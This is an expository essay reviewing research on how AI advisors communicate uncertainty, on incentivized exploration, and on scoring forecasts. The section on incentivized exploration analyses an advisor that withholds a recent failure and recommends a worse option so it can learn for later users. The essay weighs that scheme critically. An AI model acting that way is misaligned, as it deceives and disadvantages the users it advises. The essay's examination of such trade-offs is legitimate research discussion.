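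Even a very wide range need not reduce trust much. In a third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. That range is wider than B's in proportion to the estimate, but trust in the number fell by only a tenth of a point, which could be chance. When the text gave the same range as "±99,000", trust fell by about half a point. In a fourth experiment, on migration figures, neither format significantly reduced trust, so the drop with "±" may not be reliable. In that experiment, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

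Adding a single cautious word, "estimated" or "around", to a figure did not make it seem more uncertain than the number alone.

On the BBC website, 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" raised the figure's perceived uncertainty from 3.31 to 3.56 and had no significant effect on trust. These readers already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar AI advisor. None of the five experiments asked participants to use the numbers to make a decision.

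### The precision of an average

Readers can also misunderstand what a range covers. Scientists often report inferential uncertainty (how precisely their data determine an average) but less often report outcome variability (how much individual results differ).

The 95% interval for A's success rate is about 52% to 58%. For the well-tested option that succeeded 500 times in 1,000 tries, it is about 47% to 53%. The intervals barely overlap on a chart, so A looks like the clear winner, and on average it is. But if someone tries each option once, A succeeds and the other fails 27.5% of the time, the reverse happens 22.5% of the time, and otherwise the results are the same. With a hundred times as much data and the same success rates, the intervals would be a tenth as wide, but the odds for a single try would not change.

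Experts confuse these two kinds of uncertainty too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments that showed the same findings to medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Some saw only the precision of the average, some only the variability of outcomes, and some both. Showing only the precision led people to significantly overestimate treatment effects. People who saw both judged the results more accurately, and their other impressions of the findings were about the same on average.

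An advisor could therefore make A look too dependable by showing only its narrow interval. One remedy is to also show how many successes the user should expect in ten tries. A will succeed between three and eight times in about 95% of such runs, and B between one and nine times in about 92%. These ranges include both chance in individual tries and uncertainty about the success rate. They also show that A's next few results are hard to predict despite its long record.

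Zhang and colleagues measured how people perceived findings, but a more accurate perception does not guarantee a better choice. Someone who overestimates A's advantage over the 50% option will still correctly choose A. The error matters when A costs more or has side effects, because the user may then accept too much expense or harm for a small improvement.

### Confidence shown beside a forecast

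An advisor can show a forecast's numerical spread and a separate rating of how much to trust the forecast. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments on charts that combine the two. Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. Each chart showed a wind forecast with an interval around it, and participants chose whether to leave the circuit on or switch it off.

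Participants earned 5 cents for a correct choice, lost 2 cents for switching the circuit off, and lost 10 cents for leaving it on when the wind passed 50 miles per hour. With these payments, switching off is the better choice once the chance of the wind passing that speed is above 35%. Participants knew the rules, so they had the information they needed to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues had urged experimenters in 2025 to make sure of this.

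In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 charts. Some charts carried a line of text stating that the forecasters had low or high confidence, and others had no such line. The table compares low confidence with no statement:

| Chance of passing the threshold | Best-paid choice | Effect of "low confidence" on the odds of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave on | No clear change |
| 25% | Leave on | Up 84% |
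| 50% | Switch off | Down 26% |
| 75% | Switch off | Down 42% |
| 95% | Switch off | No clear change |

The low-confidence label made people switch off more often when the risk was modest and less often when it was high, as if they had moved the stated probability towards the middle. High confidence had little effect, except at 95%, where it led more people to switch off.

The outcomes behind the charts matched the stated probabilities whatever the label, so in all three rows with a clear effect, the label moved people away from the choice that paid best under the payment rule. At 75%, leaving the circuit on paid an average of 8 cents less than switching it off.

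Outside the experiment, the same reaction could be sensible. If forecasters with low confidence tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, it is reasonable to move their 75% towards the usual rate. But B's 50% is a posterior mean, which already includes that correction, so a "low confidence" label beside it could lead users to apply the correction a second time.

The second experiment (314 people) and the third (312) compared text with visual signals. These signals were blur, transparency and a red-yellow-green scale, shown either as icons under the chart or on the forecast interval itself. Most worked about as well as text. Transparent icons and a dark blurred edge around the interval increased the difference between low and high confidence at risks of 5% and 25% and reduced it at 50% and 75%. "Medium" confidence had no consistent effect of its own.

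Fygenson and colleagues found that participants rated the traffic-light colours as a natural sign of danger as well as uncertainty. Text, blurred icons and transparent overlays suggested danger much less. An advisor that marks B in red because only two results exist might therefore lead users to think that B is hazardous.

The participants were members of the public. In earlier work with a similar task, experienced grid operators responded to different displays much as these participants did, but accepted much less risk overall.

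### When the label names the source

People separate randomness from missing knowledge in everyday speech, and Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) argue that the distinction also affects how extreme people's judgments are. If so, people might respond differently when an AI advisor names the source of its uncertainty.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested this with house prices, in two online experiments of 80 people each. Participants saw a few facts about a house, such as its living space and number of bedrooms, and guessed its price. They then saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their guess. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

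weight = (revised guess − first guess) / (AI's estimate − first guess).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they fully adopted its estimate, which the researchers took to be the midpoint of the range.

In the first experiment, half of the participants learned that the AI's uncertainty came from randomness in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Each person priced 12 houses. Both groups relied less on the AI as its ranges widened. The decline was about 50% steeper in the group told about gaps in knowledge, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues nevertheless treat the difference as a finding in their conclusion, which is more than the data support.

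Participants revised their first guess much less when it already lay inside the AI's range. A wide range is more likely to contain the guess, so people can take the AI's uncertainty as confirmation. B's range of 14% to 86% has this weakness because it contains almost any guess a user might make.

The second experiment compared a single range with a range plus separate ratings for the two sources, from "very low" to "very high". Each participant priced 16 homes. The average weight was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, a difference that could easily be chance. Within the group that saw the ratings, the weight fell by similar amounts for both sources, compared with a rating of "very low":

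| Rating | Randomness in the data | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

These figures are for people whose first guess lay outside the AI's range. None of the differences between the columns was significant. When both ratings were "very high", people ignored the AI completely in at least half of the responses. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw separate ratings rejected the advice more often when uncertainty from either source was high, though the result for lack of knowledge again fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

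Misunderstood definitions probably don't explain the similar responses, because participants had to complete a tutorial and pass a test on the two terms before starting. But the experiments had so few participants that they could have missed a modest difference.

### How much weight the advice deserves

In theory, the source of the uncertainty should affect how far someone relies on a prediction. Suppose a house's sale price equals the typical price for such a house plus random variation. The user's guess at the typical price has an error with standard deviation u, and the AI's has an error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of a combined guess that gives weight w to the AI is

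w²s² + (1 − w)²u² + the variance of the random variation.

The last term doesn't depend on w, so the best weight is u²/(u² + s²). This is the shrinkage factor b again, with the user's own knowledge in place of the prior.

If the user is typically wrong by $30,000 and the AI by $15,000, the best weight on the AI is 0.8. If the AI knows less about this kind of house and is typically wrong by $60,000, the best weight falls to 0.2. If instead sale prices become more erratic, the weight stays at 0.8, because the randomness affects the user's guess and the AI's equally. Epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, is therefore a reason to rely less on the AI's prediction.

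By this standard, participants in the house-price experiments should have distinguished between the labels only if the labels matched the AI's real errors. In the first experiment the labels did not match, because the researchers moved the middle of every range away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, whichever label they used. For example, a range of plus or minus 40% was centred on a price that was wrong by 30%. Treating the two labels alike was therefore sensible.

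Another experiment found a difference in the opposite direction from the formula. In *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), 240 people predicted health-insurance costs with an AI's help. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) describes the same task and number of participants, so the two papers most likely report one experiment rather than two. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing none, and showing randomness in the data reduced it more. The 2025 paper also reports that people trusted predictions shown with low uncertainty more than predictions shown alone.

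One possible explanation is that people see randomness as a reason to doubt the AI and forget that their own predictions face the same randomness. An advisor could address this by adding, "Nobody can make a much more accurate prediction." But the stronger reaction may have been reasonable if the AI's predictions were worse in the more random cases.

Showing uncertainty also modestly raised people's satisfaction with the system and their ratings of its usefulness, even though they relied on it less. A company that judged its display only by user satisfaction would miss this drop in reliance.

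### What prescribers want to see

The 136 prescribers surveyed for *The Clinician's Veto* wanted the AI to make no recommendation far more often when it had rarely seen similar patients (epistemic uncertainty, 46.9%) than when several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one (aleatoric uncertainty, 15.3%).

The scenario labelled aleatoric arguably involves missing knowledge too, since a large trial might show which drug is better. The two scenarios differ more clearly in who lacks the knowledge. In the drug scenario the whole profession lacks it, so the clinician can't simply supply what the AI is missing. With an unusual patient, the clinician may know things the AI does not, and under the formula above the AI should then get less weight.

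An advisor could therefore say whether others might have more data than it does. "Nobody has tested B more than twice" and "I have seen only two results, but your supplier may have more" can describe the same two results, but only the second gives the user a reason to look for more results elsewhere before accepting the advisor's 50%.

The clinicians also cared whether the AI's confidence was reliable. They rated the safety of two agents that pass cases to a human when their confidence is low, compared with an agent that never does. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equally safe, the agent with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06. They therefore judged it less safe to pass on cases based on unreliable confidence than to never pass them on.

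Stated uncertainty may also affect whom people blame. The clinicians rated responsibility for a harmful prescription that a doctor had reviewed and accepted. They held the doctor slightly more responsible, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5, when the AI had reported low rather than high confidence.

Most of the clinicians came from one university hospital system, and the display they prefer may not be the one that helps them prescribe well. For example, hiding recommendations protects clinicians from bad advice but also deprives them of good advice.

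### Hedges in a language model's answers

Language models usually express uncertainty in sentences instead of ranges. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on how people respond to such sentences, using answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Most also saw an AI answer to each question, and half of these answers were correct. In two groups, half the AI answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

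| | No AI answer | AI answers, no hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that first-person wording works better than general wording.

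The improvement also doesn't show that hedges helped people pick out the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People in the first-person group were correct about as often on hedged questions (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). According to an exploratory analysis, this group was more accurate because it accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The hedges probably made people more careful with the system in general, which helped because the system was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, random hedges might have made people less accurate.

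People without AI answers did best, and 92.9% of them reported doing their own internet search, compared with 19.1% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. First-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy but made people less keen to use the system, so a developer who optimised for users' wish to return would have removed the wording that helped them most.

### By word, by step or for the whole answer

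A long answer can be reliable in one part and doubtful in another. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing users which parts are doubtful helps. They gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model. Again, half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw shading on individual words.

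| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Opened a linked source | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% | No significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

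None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The shading shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely a claim is to be true. Kim and colleagues point out that such probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty.

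People who saw a percentage for each step were less confident in their own answers but less likely to check them. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. Relying on the percentages would be fine if they were accurate, but models often overstate their confidence, and people who rely on the percentages are less likely to discover this. An advisor that explains in detail why it is unsure about B could similarly discourage the user from looking for more results.

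The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The percentages for whole answers and for steps came from the model's written output, while the word shading came from its internal probabilities, and each display looked different. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs and can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

Measuring only self-reported trust would have missed the main effects. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the four groups, although agreement changed in one group and checking changed in another.

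### Predictions and choices

Of the experiments here, only the one on wind forecasts asked people to choose an action whose payoff depended on an uncertain event. In the house-price and insurance experiments, participants only estimated a number. Van der Bles et al. and Zhang et al. asked people to judge information, and the two medical-question experiments asked for facts.

None of these studies asked people to choose between a well-tested option and a little-known one. That choice differs from a prediction because people can rely less on the advice in several ways. Someone who distrusts an AI's house price can go back to their own guess, but someone who distrusts the 50% estimate for B might avoid B, try it in the hope that it is better, or look for more evidence. An average measure of reliance would not distinguish these responses.

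The prediction experiments also gave people little reason to care about the source of the uncertainty, except to judge how far to believe the AI. Participants could not order more data on a house before predicting its price. When they responded in the same way to randomness and to missing knowledge, they may have overlooked the distinction or had no use for it. The distinction is useful to someone who will choose between A and B ten times, because trying B can improve later choices. The closest evidence comes from Friedman and Zeckhauser's study, in which officials were less willing to delay when they learned that further investigation would change little. However, those officials were weighing a single action against waiting, rather than making repeated choices.

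## When may an advisor recommend an option in order to learn from it?

An advisor that serves many people can learn from all of them, so it may have a reason for recommending option B that the person asking does not share. For someone who will choose ten times, starting with B raises the expected total from 5.50 successes to 5.79, and the advisor can say so. If ten different people choose once each and follow the same plan, the expected totals are the same, but the first person's chance of success falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and the others share the gain.

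In the first case, an open recommendation is enough, provided the advisor has asked how often the user will make this choice. The second case is harder because a well-informed user who cares only about their own result will refuse. Economists and computer scientists call the problem of getting such users to try little-known options "incentivized exploration".

The problem arose in online services. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that learns from its drivers how fast each road is. Waze's president admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no data on it. Later drivers get better directions as a result, but if Waze did this too often, people would stop using it.

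### Why publishing every result is not enough

If everyone could see all the results so far, each person would pick whatever looked best, and an option that looked slightly worse might never be tried. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, proves that the chance of that option never being tried is at least the difference between the two options' initial expected values.

The proof uses the first option's expected lead over the second, which is updated as results come in. Nobody can predict whether new results will raise or lower the lead, so its average stays at the starting value, even if we stop tracking it when someone first tries the second option. People try the second option only once the lead has fallen to zero or below, so the average can stay positive only because of the cases in which nobody ever tries it. Since the lead can't exceed 1, the probability of those cases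 must be at least as large as the starting lead.

For A and B, this gives a minimum of 5%. The true figure is 100%, because A's rate is already known and further results from A can't bring it below B's 0.50. If each person chooses once and sees all earlier results, everyone will choose A.

### The obedience calculation

An advisor that knows something its users don't can sometimes change this. Suppose it alone has seen one more try of B, where a success would put the estimate for B at 0.60 and a failure at 0.40. If the try succeeded, the advisor recommends B. If it failed, the advisor still recommends B with probability p, to learn more, and otherwise recommends A.

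The user knows this policy but not the result. If the advisor recommends B, the user can work out B's expected value from the two ways in which that could have happened:

(0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5p × 0.40) / (0.5 + 0.5p).

Following the advice is worthwhile only if this is at least 0.55, so p can be at most one third. Researchers call a policy that meets this condition "incentive-compatible".

| p | How often the advisor recommends B | B's expected value, given the recommendation | User's average result from following all advice |
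|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 1/5 | 60% | 0.567 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With p = 0, the user gets the full value of the advisor's extra result, which is 0.025. With p = 1/3, exploration cancels that gain, and the user does no better than by ignoring the advisor and taking A. The value of what the advisor already knows offsets the user's expected loss from exploration, so an advisor with no private information can't persuade anyone to explore.

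Slivkins gives a general recipe in which the advisor recommends an option for exploration with a small probability ε, and otherwise recommends the best option on the evidence. Users will comply as long as ε is below one third of the average of G, where G is the amount by which the second option leads, counted as zero when it trails. Here that average is again 0.025, so ε must be below 0.8%. This limit is much stricter than the one from the exact calculation because the recipe has to work for any kind of exploration.

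Exploring after a failure also requires a large sacrifice. The next user to try B gives up 0.15 in expected value, and even if that try succeeds, B's estimate only returns to 0.50. B would need two successes in a row to overtake A. A plan to run up to two more tries, stopping if the first one fails, would need about 40 later users for its expected benefit to offset its expected loss.

### Where the first private result comes from

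The calculation assumed that the advisor already had an extra result for B. In Kremer and colleagues' original model, the advisor gets its private information from the familiar option. Each option has a fixed payoff that nobody knows until someone tries it. The first user takes the option that looks better, and only the advisor sees the payoff. The lower that payoff is, the sooner the advisor tells a later user to try the second option. Once users have tried both options, everyone after them gets the better one. A user told to try the second option can't tell whether the first had a low payoff, the second has already proved better, or the advisor is exploring.

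This can't work if the familiar option is certain to beat the other's expected value, as A is, because no private news about the familiar option could justify a switch. To persuade anyone to try B, the advisor would first have to get a result for B in some other way, such as by paying for it.

The advisor could also rely on users not knowing their place in line. Suppose ten people choose once each. The advisor recommends B to the first, then recommends B to the other nine if it succeeded and A if it failed. On average it recommends B 5.5 times, and 3.2 of those tries succeed, or 58%. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the ten should therefore follow a recommendation of B, although someone who knew they were first should not.

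Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) generalize this idea in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*. Some learning algorithms guarantee that, averaged over all the times they recommended an option, switching to another would have gained very little. A user who is unsure of their place in line can treat that average as a forecast of what they would gain by switching. The advisor then doesn't need to know its users' beliefs, and those beliefs can differ, though each user must think that every option has some real chance of being the best. Modest uncertainty about position can be enough. In the paper's example, users can know their place in a line of more than 100,000 to within about 500.

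### What obedience costs in learning

Researchers measure the loss from exploration as regret, the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) shows how to convert any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations users have reason to follow, increasing regret by only a constant factor. That factor doesn't grow with the number of users, but it can be enormous. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) shows that for common types of prior, the number of rounds needed to get started grows moderately with the number of options and exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs, so users who are nearly certain that an option is mediocre are very hard to persuade to try it.

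Sellke and Slivkins also found that Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each option, becomes incentive-compatible once the advisor has enough initial results for every option. With some priors, the number of results needed per option grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. The advisor could pay for those results, or a platform could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to cover that restaurant's results.

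This depends on what users don't know, which the advisor can't always control. With B, a friend mentioning that the last try failed would be enough to make a user refuse. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, consider a case in which each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing all the earlier results. An informed user will refuse an exploratory recommendation whenever the familiar option has done well. Since the advisor can't tell who is informed, it can't make an exploratory recommendation that everyone has reason to follow, and it may never explore. A better-designed message can still produce exploration in this example, but in others no message works.

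### The conflict with separate reporting

An advisor that reports expected value and uncertainty separately would have to tell the user that B has now succeeded once in three tries and has an expected value of 0.40. The user would then choose A, so the scheme works only if the advisor withholds that result.

The theory assumes that users know the advisor's policy, and the advisor could publish the rule "after a failure, I still recommend B one time in five", but it can't publish the latest result. If a user asks how likely B is to succeed, the advisor could answer 57%, which is correct as an average over all its recommendations of B. After a failure, however, the advisor knows that the probability for this user is 40%.

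There is a serious argument for withholding the result, since disclosure can stop learning altogether and leave later users worse off. Kremer and colleagues cite a court order that made the Israeli government reveal the outcomes of children's liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations in Israel virtually stopped. Reporting the uncertainty more carefully might not have helped, since a parent choosing once should go by the expected value. Supporters of withholding can also point out that users who know the policy do at least as well on average as they would by always taking A.

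That comparison makes the scheme look better than it is, because the advisor could disclose the result instead of withholding it. An honest report would give the user 0.575 on average, and any exploration leaves them with less. The loss also falls entirely on people who come after a failure, and the advisor knows who they are. A doctor, or anyone else with a duty to the person they are advising, would struggle to defend recommending a 40% option over a 55% one by pointing to an average.

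The argument also assumes that users understand the policy and can do the calculation. Slivkins notes that the standard model leaves out people who dislike being singled out for exploration or who won't follow a recommendation without supporting evidence. Someone who takes "I recommend B" to mean "B is your best option" has not accepted the policy, even if the terms of service describe it.

Withholding what the advisor knows is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm and the same people keep coming back. A driver who loses three minutes on an untested road will probably gain from other drivers' tests that same week, so exploration may serve that driver's own interests in the long run. But a patient choosing a one-time treatment has no later choices that could make up for the loss, so the advisor should disclose what it knows and find another way to learn.

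### Payment, consent and partial data

Payment is the simplest alternative. If a success is worth $100 to the user, trying B once costs them $5 in expected value, and an advisor that pays them $5 can tell them everything. Each later user gains $2.50 from the result, so the payment is worthwhile if more than two people follow. After a failure, another try costs $15. Payment doesn't slow learning, because the advisor can buy results as fast as it can afford them. If money is short, Kremer and colleagues advise spending it all on the second user and relying on private information for everyone after that.

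Asking for consent costs less than paying users but takes longer. The advisor could say, "A is the better bet for you. Trying B would lower your chance of success from 55% to 50%, but the result would help people who choose after you. Would you be willing to try it?" If one user in 20 agrees, an average of 19 people will choose A before anyone tries B. Each of them misses the 0.025 that the result would have been worth, or about half a success in total. That is ten times the cost of paying the first user, but still small if thousands of people choose later. The people who agree may also differ from those who don't, which would make their results less useful for predicting how B would work for everyone else.

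Medical trials already depend on consent. In the 2019 Microsoft Research article *Incentivizing information explorers (when they'd really rather exploit)*, Slivkins describes a trial as an algorithm that assigns drugs to patients while trading off exploration and exploitation, and asks how to give people better reasons to take part. One way to do this with full disclosure is to offer participants benefits such as closer follow-up or a right to switch treatments early.

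An advisor could also let users opt in ahead of time to occasional exploratory recommendations, in return for benefiting from other people's results. This works best for users who expect to return. This general consent is weaker than consent to a particular try, since someone who gave it might still refuse to try B if they knew it had just failed.

*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing each user only some of the real results from earlier users. The platform decides in advance whose results each user will see, so it can't pick the ones that make an option look good. In the simplest version, it divides early users into groups that see only their own group's results. By chance, the leading option does badly in some groups, and their members try something else. Later users see all the groups' results.

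This simple version learns slowly. Over a million users, its regret is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the best algorithms, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more elaborate version with several levels of groups matches the best rate and still shows each user a substantial fraction of the history. Users can take the data at face value and don't have to work out why the platform recommended something.

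Showing users partial data is more compatible with separate reporting than giving them a bare recommendation, because the advisor can report the successes and tries in the sample and say that it is a sample. But the conflict remains. A group that knew A's success rate would have no reason to try B, so the platform would have to hide most of A's thousand results. Some users would then choose an option they would have rejected if they had seen the full record.

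### How people explore by themselves

How much an advisor needs any of these methods depends on how willing people are to explore without them. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, a study in the journal eLife, examined how people explore when they can do so without giving up any reward. In each round, 194 participants saw four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. They repeatedly chose between two of the tables and turned over one card, which earned them nothing but information. At the end of the round, they had to say which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

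People mostly chose the table they were less certain about. But when they knew very little about either table, as in about a fifth of the choices, they preferred the one they knew better. The researchers think this saves mental effort. It is unclear whether it harmed learning. People who avoided uncertainty this way did better on the tests overall, but worse once the researchers adjusted for how strongly they sought uncertainty the rest of the time.

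The experiment had no equivalent of A's reliable 55%, so it doesn't show how much people would give up to explore. It does suggest that someone facing several unfamiliar options may choose the least unfamiliar one, even when they would give up nothing by learning about the others. An advisor might do better to suggest one new option at a time, alongside a familiar one, though the study didn't test advice.

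### Advice to explore and help with searching

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, did test advice, in an online experiment with 587 people. Participants chose 70 times among ten boxes with different average payoffs, so the person who explored also got the benefit. They played three such games alone and then three more, most of them with an algorithm that marked one box as its recommendation. The algorithm scored each box by its expected payoff plus an exploration bonus, and the researchers varied the size of the bonus. These are the results from the second set of games:

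| Advice | Choices that matched the advice (out of 70) | Average points per choice | Rated helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.9 | – |
| Small bonus | 57 | 60.4 | 0.67 |
| Medium bonus | 54 | 60.8 | 0.65 |
| Large bonus | 35 | 60.0 | 0.45 |

People followed the most exploratory algorithm's advice far less often, although in simulations it earned as much as the algorithm with the small bonus. Some of this gap would exist even if people ignored the advice, because an algorithm with a small bonus often recommends the box a person would have picked anyway. But Bao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each recommendation influenced people, after allowing for their earlier habits, and found that people were more inclined to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did.

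The researchers suggest that people take consistent advice as a sign of expertise and exploratory advice as a sign of randomness, but they didn't test this directly. Ignoring the advice also made the problem worse. The neglected boxes remained uncertain, so the algorithm kept recommending them.

The algorithm never explained its recommendations. Participants saw a yellow square around a box but couldn't tell whether it was recommended because it looked good or because little was known about it. A truthful explanation, such as "Try this one, because you have 60 choices left and know nothing about it," might have persuaded more people. An advisor has good reason to give such an explanation when the users themselves benefit from what is learned, but the experiment didn't test how much it would help.

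An advisor can help people search for themselves instead of recommending options. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, built an assistant on GPT-4o mini that summarised users' notes and asked what they still needed to know. Users uncovered facts about two options, one at a time, and then chose between them. The main experiment had 54 participants, who lost 3 points for each fact they uncovered and gained 50 if they chose the better option.

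People with the assistant chose the better option more often, especially when important and unimportant facts came in random order. They also compared the options more and uncovered more facts. Short summaries of the main point seemed to lead to less excessive searching than detailed ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

People can search too much. If we read the paper's estimates as simple differences, the assistant raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, worth about 9 points per decision, but users also uncovered about nine more facts, which lowered their score by 28 points. Bonuses for identifying the most important facts may have made up some of the difference. An assistant that encourages people to explore should therefore also tell them when another fact is unlikely to change their choice.

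## How could such advice be evaluated?

Someone who follows good advice to choose option A will still fail 45% of the time, so one outcome is weak evidence about an advisor. Even a long run of outcomes tests only part of a full recommendation. The advisor also describes how little is known about the expected value, estimates what a trial would be worth, and is supposed to help the user choose better. Testing the expected value and each of these other parts requires different data, which get harder to collect roughly in that order.

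### Scoring the expected value

When a success is worth 1, the expected value is also a probability, and an evaluator can score it against results with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains, the average score is best when the forecast matches the process that generates the outcomes. The Brier score is a common example. It is the squared difference between the forecast p and the result y, which is 1 or 0, so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the average score is

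q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is randomness that no forecaster can avoid. The other term disappears only when p equals q, so a forecaster who believes q does best by reporting it. Here is what an advisor that believes in B's 0.50 should expect from reporting various numbers:

| Number reported for B | Where it comes from | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Posterior mean | 0.250 |
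| 0.40 | Marked down "to be safe" | 0.260 |
| 0.72 | Exploration bonus added | 0.298 |
| 0.09 | Miller's lower bound | 0.418 |

Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the evaluator used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, an advisor would do best by calling A's success certain, because the expected penalty, 0.55(1 − p) + 0.45p, keeps falling until p reaches 1.

Small distortions take a lot of data to detect. Reporting 0.40 instead of 0.50 worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.10. An evaluator would need about 400 options like B before the average difference was twice its standard error.

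Calibration is the more familiar check. The evaluator takes all the options that the advisor gave about a 50% chance of success and sees whether about half of them succeed, then does the same for the other percentages. An advisor can pass this check without helping anyone choose between options. Suppose half the options succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. An advisor that gives every option a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.09 of an advisor that gives each option its true rate.

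Overall calibration can also hide errors about little-known options. Among options put at 50%, those with short records might succeed 40% of the time and those with long records 60%, which averages out to 50% if the groups are equally large. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes checking calibration separately for each distribution of belief that a model reports. If a model passes, its stated uncertainty gives no further information about the next result once its stated average is known. This directly tests whether an advisor was right not to mark B down. If options with short records succeed less often than the stated 50%, the advisor's prior is too generous, and the advisor should correct it instead of adding a penalty.

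Hoarau presents this as a test of whether epistemic uncertainty is trustworthy, but the condition compares only averages. An advisor that claimed to know B's success rate exactly would also pass, as long as half of such options succeeded.

### Telling B from a fair coin

Option B and a coin known to be fair both get a probability of 0.50 for the next result. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, make the general point that equal probabilities can represent either complete ignorance or precise knowledge that the outcomes are equally likely. An evaluator could not distinguish the two cases by collecting more single results. If they tried a thousand options with B's record once each and tossed a thousand fair coins once each, both groups would produce about 500 successes.

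Two results per option can separate them. If θ is B's success rate, the chance that B succeeds twice is the average of θ² over the belief about θ. This equals the squared mean plus the variance, or 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

| Next two results | Option B | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| One of each | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Two failures | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A first success raises B's chance of a second to 0.60 but leaves the coin's chance unchanged. Two tries therefore give the same result 60% of the time for options like B and 50% of the time for coins. With 100 such options tried twice each, that gap is about two standard errors.

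The evaluator has to test many different options that have the same record as B. Trying B itself a thousand times would reveal only B's true rate, perhaps 0.70, which is compatible with many different beliefs about what that rate might have been.

### Can a score reward honest uncertainty?

Proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, can be used to evaluate the 0.50. The whole belief about B is what researchers call a second-order forecast, because it assigns probabilities to success rates, which are themselves probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a loss function that would reward honest second-order forecasts in the same way, and concluded that there seems to be none.

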